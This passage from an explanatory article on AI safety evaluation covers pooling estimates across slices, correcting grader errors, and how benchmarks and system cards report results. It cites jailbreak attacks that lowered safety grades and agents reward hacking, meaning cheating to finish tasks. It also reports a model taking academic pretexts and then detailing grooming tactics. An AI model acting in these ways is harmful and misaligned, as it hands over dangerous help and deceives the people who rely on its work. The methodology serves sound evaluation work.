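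average rate + B × (slice's measured rate − average rate), with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the slice's measured rate, and τ, which the model estimates from the data, is the standard deviation of the true rates across slices. A slice with few cases has a large σ and a small B, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average. If the true rates barely differ, as in the invented test where they were all 2%, τ is close to zero and the misleading 5% at the top of the table shrinks to nearly 2%.

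*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that the UK AI Security Institute built for hierarchical Bayesian models. For pass-or-fail results, the model assumes that the number of successes among the nⱼ cases in group j follows a binomial distribution with probability pⱼ. It converts each pⱼ to log-odds, ln[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)], and assumes that the log-odds of all groups come from one normal distribution. It estimates the mean and spread of that distribution together with the group rates, starting from prior distributions that specify which values are plausible. This produces a range of probable rates for each group instead of a single figure.

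In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The pooled estimates of its accuracy were 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). These were close to the plain averages because pooling moves estimates toward the middle only slightly when there are so many questions. Pooling matters far more for the expensive agent tests that Luettgau and colleagues have in mind, which may have fewer than 20 results per group. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same package, found that its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups.

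The added precision depends on added assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, applied a closely related type of statistical model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models often gave narrower intervals than ordinary averages did, provided that their assumptions suited the data.

When slices combine several dimensions, the estimate for each one can draw on data from more related slices. An estimate for Hindi prompts about fraud can use results from other Hindi slices and from fraud slices in other languages. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested this idea on hospital records, where an algorithm picked diabetes patients for extra care. They divided a sample of 5,000 patients by race, age and sex into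 32 groups. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and the group of Hispanic women over 80 had only six.

One regression method predicts a group's result from a term for each race, age band and sex, plus a term for each combination of the three. A penalty pushes the terms towards zero unless the data support them. The estimates were much more accurate than plain group averages for groups of 25 or fewer, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as they should.

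The same approach can test whether a model does worse on a combination than its results for the category and the language separately would predict. The evaluator fits one regression with terms for category and language only and another that adds terms for their combinations, then checks whether the second fits significantly better. If it does not, and the slices are large enough for the test to detect a meaningful difference, a weakness in Hindi fraud prompts may only reflect separate weaknesses in Hindi and in fraud, which a developer would fix differently.

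### When pooling hides the bad slice

Herlihy and colleagues say that their estimates are more accurate because they are biased. The bias draws the estimates for unusual groups towards the rest. This lowers the error averaged over all groups, but a worst-slice test is meant to measure the one group whose estimate it makes worse. The next table applies the simple formula to slices from a test with an average failure rate of 2% and a spread between slices (τ) of one percentage point.

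| Failures in the slice | Measured rate | Weight on the slice's own data (B) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 5% | 34% | 3.0% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 5% | 84% | 4.5% |
| 6 in 20 | 30% | 9% | 4.6% |

The estimates in the top two rows are reasonable corrections. In the last row, the AI model failed on 6 of 20 requests, which would happen about twice in a million tests if the true rate were 2%, yet the pooled estimate is below a 5% limit. A binomial model on the log-odds scale with a similar spread gives about 6%, which is slightly better but would still mislead anyone deciding whether to release the AI model. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), a textbook, lists making estimates less susceptible to outliers as an advantage of pooling, but here the outlier is what the evaluator was looking for.

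The prior distributions can make this worse. In the HiBayES example, the prior for the spread between groups favours values around 0.1 on the log-odds scale. If the spread stayed at 0.1 and the average failure rate were 2%, the model would put most slices' true rates between 1.8% and 2.2%, and would estimate 2.1% for the slice with 6 failures in 20. The coding and reasoning results had enough data to overcome this prior, but a few dozen safety cases might not. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which is essential for rare failures.

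Their rule of treating two results as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other is also risky for small slices. A slice with ten cases has such a wide interval that it could easily contain the interval of a much safer slice.

Pooled estimates are useful for ranking ordinary slices and deciding where to look next, but a decision about whether a slice meets its limit should use the exact bound from that slice's own cases. It helps to publish both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, similarly fitted one set of models that treated its five tasks independently and another that pooled them. A large gap between a slice's pooled and separate estimates is a good reason to retest it.

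### Errors by the grader

Fresh cases and pooling don't correct for a grader that is consistently wrong in one slice, because it will make the same mistakes on the new cases. Two rates describe a pass-or-fail grader: the detection rate d, which is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of safe responses it flags.

A grader with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still badly overestimate the failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2%, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Out of 100,000 responses, 200 are unsafe, and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 safe responses. With 1,178 flags in total, the reported failure rate is about 1.2%, roughly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged responses are unsafe.

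In general, if θ is the true failure rate, the grader reports

p = θd + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (p − f) / (d − f)

which in this example is (0.01178 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.002. Statisticians know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models.

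Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw score overstates failure rates below a threshold and understates those above it. In the terms used here, the threshold is f / (f + 1 − d), which is 9% for the example grader. A bad slice with a true failure rate of 25% would look slightly better, at 23%, while a good slice with a true rate of 0.2% would look much worse, at 1.2%.

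The correction is only as good as the estimates of d and f, which come from cases that people have also judged. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

where n is the number of machine-graded responses, and people have reviewed m₀ safe responses and m₁ unsafe ones. With 10,000 machine grades, 500 safe reviews and 100 unsafe reviews, the standard error in the example is 0.51 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate itself. Nearly all of it comes from the false-alarm term. Even 10,000 reviewed safe responses would leave an error of 0.16 points.

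The correction fails when the grader flags nothing, because with p = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the detection rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on customer-service style agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the check reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula is therefore least useful for slices in which the grader found no failures, which is where its misses matter most.

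### Why error rates must come from the same slice

Measuring d and f once and applying them to every slice would save a lot of human work, but it can make slices appear to differ when they do not. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2% in both English and Hindi, but the grader's false-alarm rate is 1% in English and 3% in Hindi. The grader would flag 3.2% of Hindi responses as failures. Correcting that figure with the English error rates would give 2.4%, twelve times the true rate.

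Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of instability in practice. The paper measures a grader's quality by J = d − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. Two language models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and a third, Mistral Large, graded the answers. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. In biology, it was 0.09 and 0.38. The correction divides by J, so any mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when J is small. In biology, applying one set of error rates to both models made the better model appear clearly worse. In one of Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates gave worse results than using the raw grades.

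The reliability of safety graders also varies by subject and language. In the joint government exercise, Vij and colleagues found that machine and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages. Jailbreak prompts produced the most disagreement in every non-English language in which the institutes tested them, while privacy prompts produced the most in English. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared machine graders with one another. The graders agreed much more about violence than about one category of misuse, and within that category they agreed least on whether a response was safe. Some graders must be wrong wherever they disagree, although agreement does not prove that they are right.

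High overall agreement with human reviewers does not rule out a false gap either. In the invented comparison of English and Hindi, the grader is correct on 99% of English responses and 97% of Hindi ones. With 1,000 responses in each language, the false gap would still be about three standard errors wide, enough for most readers to believe it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a demonstration in which a real grader with "substantial agreement" led to a significant finding that was entirely false. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

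The evaluator should therefore measure grading error rates separately for each slice, language, and model being compared. But the correction formula requires thousands of reviews per slice, which is infeasible for a table with a hundred slices.

### Combining machine grades with human reviews

Prediction-powered inference needs fewer assumptions about the grader. People review a random sample of the responses, and the machine grades all of them. For one slice, the estimated failure rate is

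human rate in the sample + b × (machine rate in the whole slice − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose a slice has 2,000 responses and the machine flags 12% of them. People review 200 at random and judge 6% unsafe, while the machine flags 10% of the same 200. With b = 1, the estimate is 6% + (12% − 10%) = 8%. The sample contained a smaller share of flagged responses than the full slice, so the method raises the estimate to compensate. With b = 0, the estimate would be the human rate alone, 6%. The evaluator can also choose b from the data, giving the machine's grades more weight when they track the human ones.

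*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) introduced the stratified version, which makes this calculation in each stratum and combines the results using the weights wₖ. Each slice gets its own correction, so a grader that scores Hindi answers too low no longer distorts the comparison with English.

The human sample must be random within the slice. If the reviewers saw a higher proportion of unsafe responses than the slice contains, the unweighted estimate could be biased. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction using d and f remains valid despite this mismatch, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is actually safe. Fiedler's results suggest that this condition often fails, which makes random review the safer choice.

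### How many human reviews to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many reviews the machine grades can replace. Let R² be the squared correlation between human and machine grades. To match the precision of n* human reviews, an evaluator with N machine-graded responses needs n human reviews, where

1 / n* = R² / N + (1 − R²) / n

With R² = 0.7, 65 human reviews plus 2,000 machine grades are as informative as 200 human reviews alone. More machine grades would reduce the number of human reviews needed, but never below 200 × (1 − R²) = 60.

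For safety tests everything depends on R², and R² depends on how common failures are. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the formula for a pass-or-fail grader:

R² = (d − f)² θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

The table applies it to the same grader as before, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms. The last column assumes unlimited machine grades.

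| True failure rate | Rate the grader reports | Share of flags that are real | R² | Human reviews that match 1,000 without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 15% | 0.14 | 864 |
| 2% | 2.8% | 65% | 0.57 | 426 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% | 0.80 | 201 |
| 25% | 23.3% | 97% | 0.83 | 168 |

The same grader replaces four fifths of the human work in a slice with a 10% failure rate and almost none where failures are rarest. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worthwhile when R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By that standard, this grader is good enough for a weak slice but not for a strong one. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum suits ordinary quality scores but is too low for rare failures, because with a failure rate of 0.2%, 15 reviews would find no failures 97% of the time.

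Evaluators have to estimate R² from a pilot, and Kim warns that an overestimate leads to too few reviews. The calculation also assumes human judgments are correct, although reviewers disagree about borderline answers too.

### Where to spend the reviews

Kim's formula also shows how to divide human reviews between slices. If the slices have equal variance, people should review a share of each slice proportional to √(1 − R²), so they review a larger share where the machine is less reliable. In an example with two slices of 500 responses and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan reviews 33 responses in the first and 61 in the second, 94 in all. A plan that concentrates on the first slice needs 195 reviews for the same precision.

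That comparison makes the best plan look more valuable than it is. Reviewing the same share of both slices would take about 101 reviews, only seven more than the best plan. Kim's largest reported saving over reviewing equal shares was 12.9%, for R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. These plans are also designed to make the overall average precise. An evaluator who needs a usable result for every slice should apply the formula to each slice separately, which will often mean more reviews in the small slices.

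The machine's scores can also guide which responses to review within a slice. Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted responses into ten bins by machine score, reviewed the same share of each bin, and averaged the human judgments, weighting each bin by its size. On eight tests of which response people preferred, sampling without these bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the bins, the best possible linear prediction-powered correction lowered the error by only another 1.00% to 3.48%. Most of the benefit of the machine scores came from spreading the sample evenly across them, so binning is a sensible first method for a team without a statistician.

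Moving reviews away from bins where the machine was confident had much less predictable results. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the machine rated the answers in its top bin almost certain to be good, so the rule cut that bin from 25 reviews to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. If a safety grader were confidently wrong about one kind of request, the rule would likewise move reviews away from those requests.

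Shen and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. They restrict the detection and false-alarm rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce. On SafeRLHF, a set of responses with human safety labels, this reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with existing methods, and by more than 30% when they had few labels and divided the responses by the grader's confidence. They also show that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimated failure rate far more than an error in the detection rate.

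In a slice where failures are rare, people can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged response. The example grader would flag about 118 of 10,000 responses, and about 18 of those would be real failures. The evaluator can then estimate the total without the false-alarm rate by dividing the confirmed failures by the detection rate, which gives 18 / 0.9 = 20 failures, or 0.2% of the slice.

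Reading the flagged responses does not reveal the failures that the grader missed. To measure the detection rate, the evaluator can run the grader on known unsafe responses from the same slice and language. The evaluator should still review a random sample of unflagged responses, in case the model fails in a way that those examples do not cover. The 18 confirmed failures imply 20 in total if the grader catches 90% of them, but about 90 if it catches only about a fifth, as the check in *Catching One in Five* did.

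## How benchmarks and model reports break down their scores

Readers of a published test have only the figures in the report, whereas an evaluator who doubts a result can reread the flagged responses or run more cases. To find the worst slice, readers need each slice's failure rate and number of cases, and some way to tell whether failures come from a weak safeguard or a hard set of prompts. AILuminate, two newer benchmarks and the developers' system cards each provide part of this information.

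### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark with 12 hazard categories, gives every system an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. MLCommons first calculates a score S, the percentage of responses that its grading models judge unsafe. It then divides this by a reference system's score on the same prompts:

S* = S(system under test) / S(reference)

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
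| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

Ghosh and colleagues build the reference from the two fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the benchmark. The reference score is the worse of the two models' scores, for each hazard and overall. At least two small open models therefore always earn a Good or better, and the standard should rise as such models become safer.

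Readers can learn little from the ratio about how often a system fails unless they also know how often the reference fails. They can work out the reference's failure rate from MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a detailed report on Claude 3.5 Haiku that gives the limits of each grade as percentages. The Poor grade begins at three times the reference score, so dividing that limit by three gives the reference score.

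| Hazard | Very Good up to | Reference (calculated) | Poor from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 12.2% | 24.4% | 73.2% |
| Sexual content | 12.1% | 24.1% | 72.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 11.3% | 22.5% | 67.5% |
| Violent crimes | 10.9% | 21.7% | 65.1% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 9.3% | 18.6% | 55.8% |
| Specialized advice | 9.3% | 18.5% | 55.5% |
| Intellectual property | 9.1% | 18.1% | 54.3% |
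| Defamation | 9.0% | 17.9% | 53.7% |
| Privacy | 8.6% | 17.1% | 51.3% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.8% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 7.5% | 14.9% | 44.7% |
| Hate | 5.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

These limits are surprisingly lenient. A system with a measured failure rate of 12% on indiscriminate weapons, which include chemical and biological ones, can get the same Very Good grade as a system with a rate of 0.2%. MLCommons tuned its graders to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which causes many false alarms, so the true failure rates are probably lower than the measured ones. Still, the most lenient limit in the table is for one of the gravest hazards, because the small reference models happened to do worst there.

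### A weak hazard under a good overall grade

Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in the official test, so the overall score is the plain average of the 12 hazard scores. A system can therefore do very badly on one hazard and still get a good overall grade. How badly it can do depends on the reference's overall score. The hazard limits narrow down that score but don't determine it.

The 12 reference hazard scores average 18.7%. The reference's overall score can't be higher than that, because it comes from a single model, while each hazard score comes from whichever of two models did worse. It also can't be lower than about 9.35%. The worse of two scores is never more than their sum, so the two models' overall scores must add up to at least 18.7%, and the higher one must be at least half of that.

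Assuming the lowest possible value, which makes the overall grade hardest to earn, a system needs an overall score below about 4.7% for a Very Good. A system that failed on 33.5% of the hate prompts and 2% of all the others would score 4.6% overall, so it would be graded Poor on hate and Very Good overall. On the same assumption, a system that failed on 75% of the weapons prompts and 8% of the rest would score 13.6% and be graded Good overall.

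These systems are invented, and real ones may perform more evenly across hazards. But the overall grade doesn't rule out a weak result on one hazard, so a buyer has to check the detailed report. A weak result would stand out there because each hazard gets its own grade. If several hazards share the lowest grade, though, the grades alone don't show which is worst.

### The 0.1% limit

Excellent is the only grade with an absolute limit, which for a single hazard is one unsafe response in 1,000. By the exact formula, one failure in 1,000 gives an upper confidence bound of 0.47%, so an Excellent on one hazard would not establish that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. A system with a true rate of 0.2% would earn an Excellent on that hazard about 41% of the time. An overall Excellent allows up to 12 failures in 12,000 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.16%.

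Both bounds assume independent prompts, but MLCommons let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of others. The benchmark's list of possible failures includes having too few prompts to catch rare critical events. The listed remedy is to base the number of prompts on a statistical analysis.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the graders wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe system would get about ten flags per hazard and almost never be graded Excellent. No system has yet earned that grade overall, and it is hard to know how much of this is due to false alarms.

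Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in the scores, and warn that the resulting error band can span several grades. They argue that dividing by the reference score removes much of the problem, because the same graders judged the reference. This is only partly true, because false alarms add to both scores and so pull the ratio toward 1.

Suppose the graders catch 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and the reference's true failure rate on some hazard is 10%. The reference would then score 14%. A system with a true rate of 3% would score 7.7%, a ratio of 0.55, and be graded Good when its true rate merits Very Good. A system with a true rate of 40% would score 41%, a ratio of 2.9. It would be graded Fair although it fails four times as often as the reference, which is the more serious error for a worst-slice test.

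### Results in English, French and under attack

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists overall grades for 15 systems in English. Four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair, and one, OLMo, chosen as a weak control, is Poor. Systems graded Good could differ almost threefold in how often they fail. Mistral Large was graded Fair by itself and Good with an output filter, so the entries with and without moderation can be read as slices by setting. All these models date from 2024, so the list is more useful as an example of reporting than as a guide to current models.

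The French list is much shorter, with three systems. Gemma 2 9B is graded Good in French and Very Good in English, which means it had at most half the reference's failure rate in English and more than half in French. Gemma may have failed more often in French, or the reference may have failed less often, so the grades don't establish that Gemma is less safe in French. The same page lists three models, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose developers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

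MLCommons has also published a draft test of jailbreak resistance, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which compares each system's grade on plain prompts with its grade under attack. Of the 39 systems tested, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Of those, 29 fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. None did better than Good.

The other four systems kept their grades under attack, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a drop in safety across all the models tested. If so, these four got worse but stayed within their grade bands, which can easily happen when a band is wide. On the jailbreak scale, Good covers 7.7% to 23.1%.

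MLCommons withheld the names of the 39 systems and rated each on a single scale instead of one for each of the 12 hazards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks weakened safeguards about equally across all hazards or defeated them completely for one. Attackers choose the subject as well as the technique, so a breakdown by hazard would matter more here than in the test without attacks.

### Combining tests into an index

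A benchmark can also use whole tests as its slices. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on five existing benchmarks that together covered six kinds of risk, such as fraud and harassment. They wanted comparable results, because each developer had been reporting its own narrow selection of tests. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

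Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a Safety Index, the latest attempt at a common score. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. It is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

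Models with different refusal and answer rates can get the same combined score. Suppose the score were an ordinary average with two thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score 93, and so would a model that refused 96% and answered 87%, though the first would fail on harmful requests two and a half times as often. Artificial Analysis also plots the refusal rate separately, against a measure of general intelligence, and that chart is the better starting point for a reader who cares mainly about misuse.

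Even the refusal rate is an average over different harms. Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. This makes the grading easier to defend, but the index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgment or context.

The index also tests proprietary and open-weight models in different settings. Artificial Analysis reaches proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. Testing open-weight models this way is realistic for a motivated attacker, who can leave the classifier out. But it doesn't measure the safety of a product in which a company runs an open model behind its own filter.

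Combining more tests doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of failure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models with the same family of methods that Zhang, Patel and colleagues used to compare languages. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Several of the benchmarks therefore measured much the same thing.

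They also found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover a model's score on several individual benchmarks, which cuts the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. A worst-slice test that used so few questions would save money too, but it could miss the worst slice. Ten questions can predict a total score because results on most questions rise and fall together. A model that is generally safe but fails on one subject breaks that pattern, and ten questions can't include one from each of 16 categories.

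### Separate rates for each hazard

Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, presents separate results for each hazard in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Its summary of each new model shows several rates side by side, and three of the November entries have the same three measures.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
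|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with such weapons. The third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task.

The columns measure different things, so the 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, its highest figure, doesn't mean that its cheating is a bigger problem than its help with biological weapons. Comparing models within a column is safer. Neon's rate is about twice Astra's on biological misuse, four times on chemical misuse and ten times on reward hacking, so it lags furthest behind on reward hacking.

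Each column is itself an average. Gray Swan calculates the reward hacking figure as the mean of 25 scenarios, so each scenario has a weight of 4%. Astra's 0.8% could come from occasional cheating in all 25, or from a single scenario in which it cheats in a fifth of the runs. Neon's 8.0% could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A developer would respond differently to these cases, but would need the rate for each scenario to tell them apart.

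The small gaps also need caution. Sol's and Astra's rates on biological misuse differ by 0.4 points. If the attempts were independent, each model would need roughly 30,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the counts and intervals even more important for outsiders.

### Anthropic's system cards

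Anthropic's September 2026 card on Fable 5.1 pools the single-prompt results for 16 policy areas and seven languages into one figure per model and setting, each with a margin of error. Its February and April cards also listed results for each language, but without margins of error for the individual languages.

| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
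| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | not available there |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |

The table doesn't give the number of cases, but the margins of error allow an estimate. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the usual formula gives about 53,000 independent cases for Opus 5 without a system prompt and only about 3,600 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have run fewer prompts or fewer repetitions on the newer model, or calculated the margin differently. The number of cases limits what a breakdown could have shown. An even split of 3,600 cases would leave about 230 for each policy area and 33 for each area in each language, compared with about 3,300 and 470 for 53,000 cases.

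Anthropic says below the table that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The gap is 1.67 points, so illegal substances account for more than 0.83 points. If all 16 areas had equal weight, a 16-point change in one area would move the overall score by one point, so the harmless rate on illegal substances would have dropped by more than 13 points.

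On the same assumption, the published figures put Fable 5.1's failure rate on illegal substances anywhere from just above 13% to about 80%. The lower limit is the smallest possible rise, starting from zero. For the upper limit, an overall failure rate of 5.33% across 16 areas means that the areas' rates add up to about 85 percentage points. Anthropic reports child safety, self-harm and disordered eating separately, and these account for about five of those points, which leaves about 80. With one more number in the text, readers could have had a single figure instead of this range.

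The explanation names the area where Fable 5.1 differed most from Opus 5, which is not necessarily the worst slice. An area where both models failed on 30% of prompts would contribute nothing to the gap, so it wouldn't be mentioned. The April card at least gave a minimum failure rate for illegal substances, "more than 25%", which readers could compare with the rates for other areas.

The claude.ai column is much more informative about individual areas because the failure rate is so low. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of prompts there. If all areas have equal weight, the failure rate for illegal substances would have been at most 7.5%, even if every failure had been in that area. This bound is looser for smaller slices. One area in one language would be a 112th of the test, so its failure rate could still be over 50%.

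### Areas that Anthropic reports separately

Anthropic gives its most sensitive subjects their own sections, with results for single prompts and for conversations, both without a system prompt and on claude.ai. For child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% (± 6) of conversations without a system prompt and in 100% on claude.ai. This breakdown is good because it shows the slice, the setting and the size of the difference. Experts attributed some of the failures to the model accepting an academic or protective reason for the questions and then going into specifics about grooming tactics.

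Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 100% on claude.ai. The other result's margin of ± 6 points suggests about 140 conversations. If Anthropic ran the same number on claude.ai, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate there. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also scored 100% on single prompts about child safety, again with no margin given. Readers can't apply the rule of three to these results without knowing the number of cases.

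A chart shows the conversation results for the other risk areas, in both settings. Each area has its own rubric, so the area with the lowest bar may not be the weakest. Comparing the new model with Mythos 5 within an area is still valid, and Anthropic says the new model did worse in three: tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism. It adds that the claude.ai system prompt and its production safeguards reduce these shortfalls. The table and chart exclude the production safeguards, such as real-time classifiers, so the results reflect the model's own behavior more than that of the deployed product.

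The card gives counts for one outside test, though not for its larger tables. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, using 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers could serve defence as well as attack. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. With only the number of questions and successes in each slice, a reader can calculate upper bounds on the success rate of about 3% for harmful questions and 6% for dual-use ones. These bounds apply only to this attacker and to questions like these.

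Anthropic also reruns older models when it changes a test. For one automated cyberattack test, it removed two tasks, added seven and replaced the grader, then ran four models again, eight times each. Comparisons within one card are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between cards. But a reader can follow one slice over a year only if each new card reports it.

### OpenAI's results on hard prompts

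OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra breaks down results by category and gives 95% intervals for some tests. The prompts are deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Unlike Anthropic's pooled table, a table by category shows which category has the highest error rate. But that category may not have the weakest safeguard if its prompts are harder than the others, so readers would also need an earlier model's results on the same prompts.

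The hard prompts do make rare failures easier to measure. A model that fails on 10% of the hard prompts in a category produces about 30 failures in 300 cases, enough to compare it with its successor. If only 1% of real requests in that category were as hard, and the model handled all the others safely, its failure rate in use would be 0.1%. An evaluator would then need to sample about 30,000 ordinary requests to see 30 failures.

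## Adopting worst-slice reporting and what it costs

AILuminate and the developers' system cards each report some of the figures a reader needs to judge a slice. The table below includes all of those figures, using invented results for an assistant tested on 5,000 harmful requests, plus 250 harmless requests in each slice.

| Slice | Cases | Effective sample size | Confirmed failures | Missed by grader | Failure rate | Upper bound | Limit | Over-refusal |
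|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 5% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Medical advice | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 25% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Illegal drugs | 600 | 600 | 54 | 10% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Self-harm | 600 | 600 | 3 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1% | 6.0% |
| Influence operations | 400 | 100 | 4 | 20% | 1.3% | 5.8% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Weapons | 1,400 | 1,400 | 7 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.99% | 1% | 2.4% |

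- Worst slice: illegal drugs, 10.0% (upper bound 12.4%).
- Slices too small to judge: three of six (medical advice, self-harm and influence operations).
- Overall failure rate: 3.4%, weighted by each slice's share of harmful requests in real use (fraud 40%, medical advice 45%, illegal drugs 8%, self-harm 5%, influence operations 1.5%, weapons 0.5%).

Readers can use the counts of cases and failures to check the other figures or apply their own statistics. The effective sample size shows when the cases are less informative than their number suggests. Here the 400 conversations about influence operations come from 40 scenarios, and with a correlation of one third within scenarios, they are about as informative as 100 independent conversations. Even with no failures, the upper bound on that slice's failure rate would have been 3.7%, so the test could not have shown that the slice met its 2%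 limit.

Because people read every flagged response, the only grader error left is the unsafe responses that the grader misses. The failure rate and upper bound in the table are corrected for these misses. In medical advice, people confirmed 30 failures, but the grader misses a quarter of unsafe responses, so the best estimate is 40. Without this correction, the upper bound would be 4.0%, and the slice would appear to meet its limit. The miss rate is also an estimate. If it came from 100 known unsafe responses, it could be as high as 35%, which would raise the bound to 6.2%.

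A slice is too small to judge when its failure rate is within the limit but the upper bound on that rate is not. The overall failure rate of 3.4% doesn't show when this happens, and it is a third of the rate for illegal drugs.

### The over-refusal column

Without the last column, a developer could meet every limit in the table by training the model to refuse everything. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) guards against the same problem in software that decides whether an AI system's output is good enough to use. It measures how often each decision rule releases results on tasks the system can do. One simple rule released these results 74% of the time at a strict setting and 99% at a looser one, but the looser setting also wrongly released 6.7% of results on tasks the system could not do.

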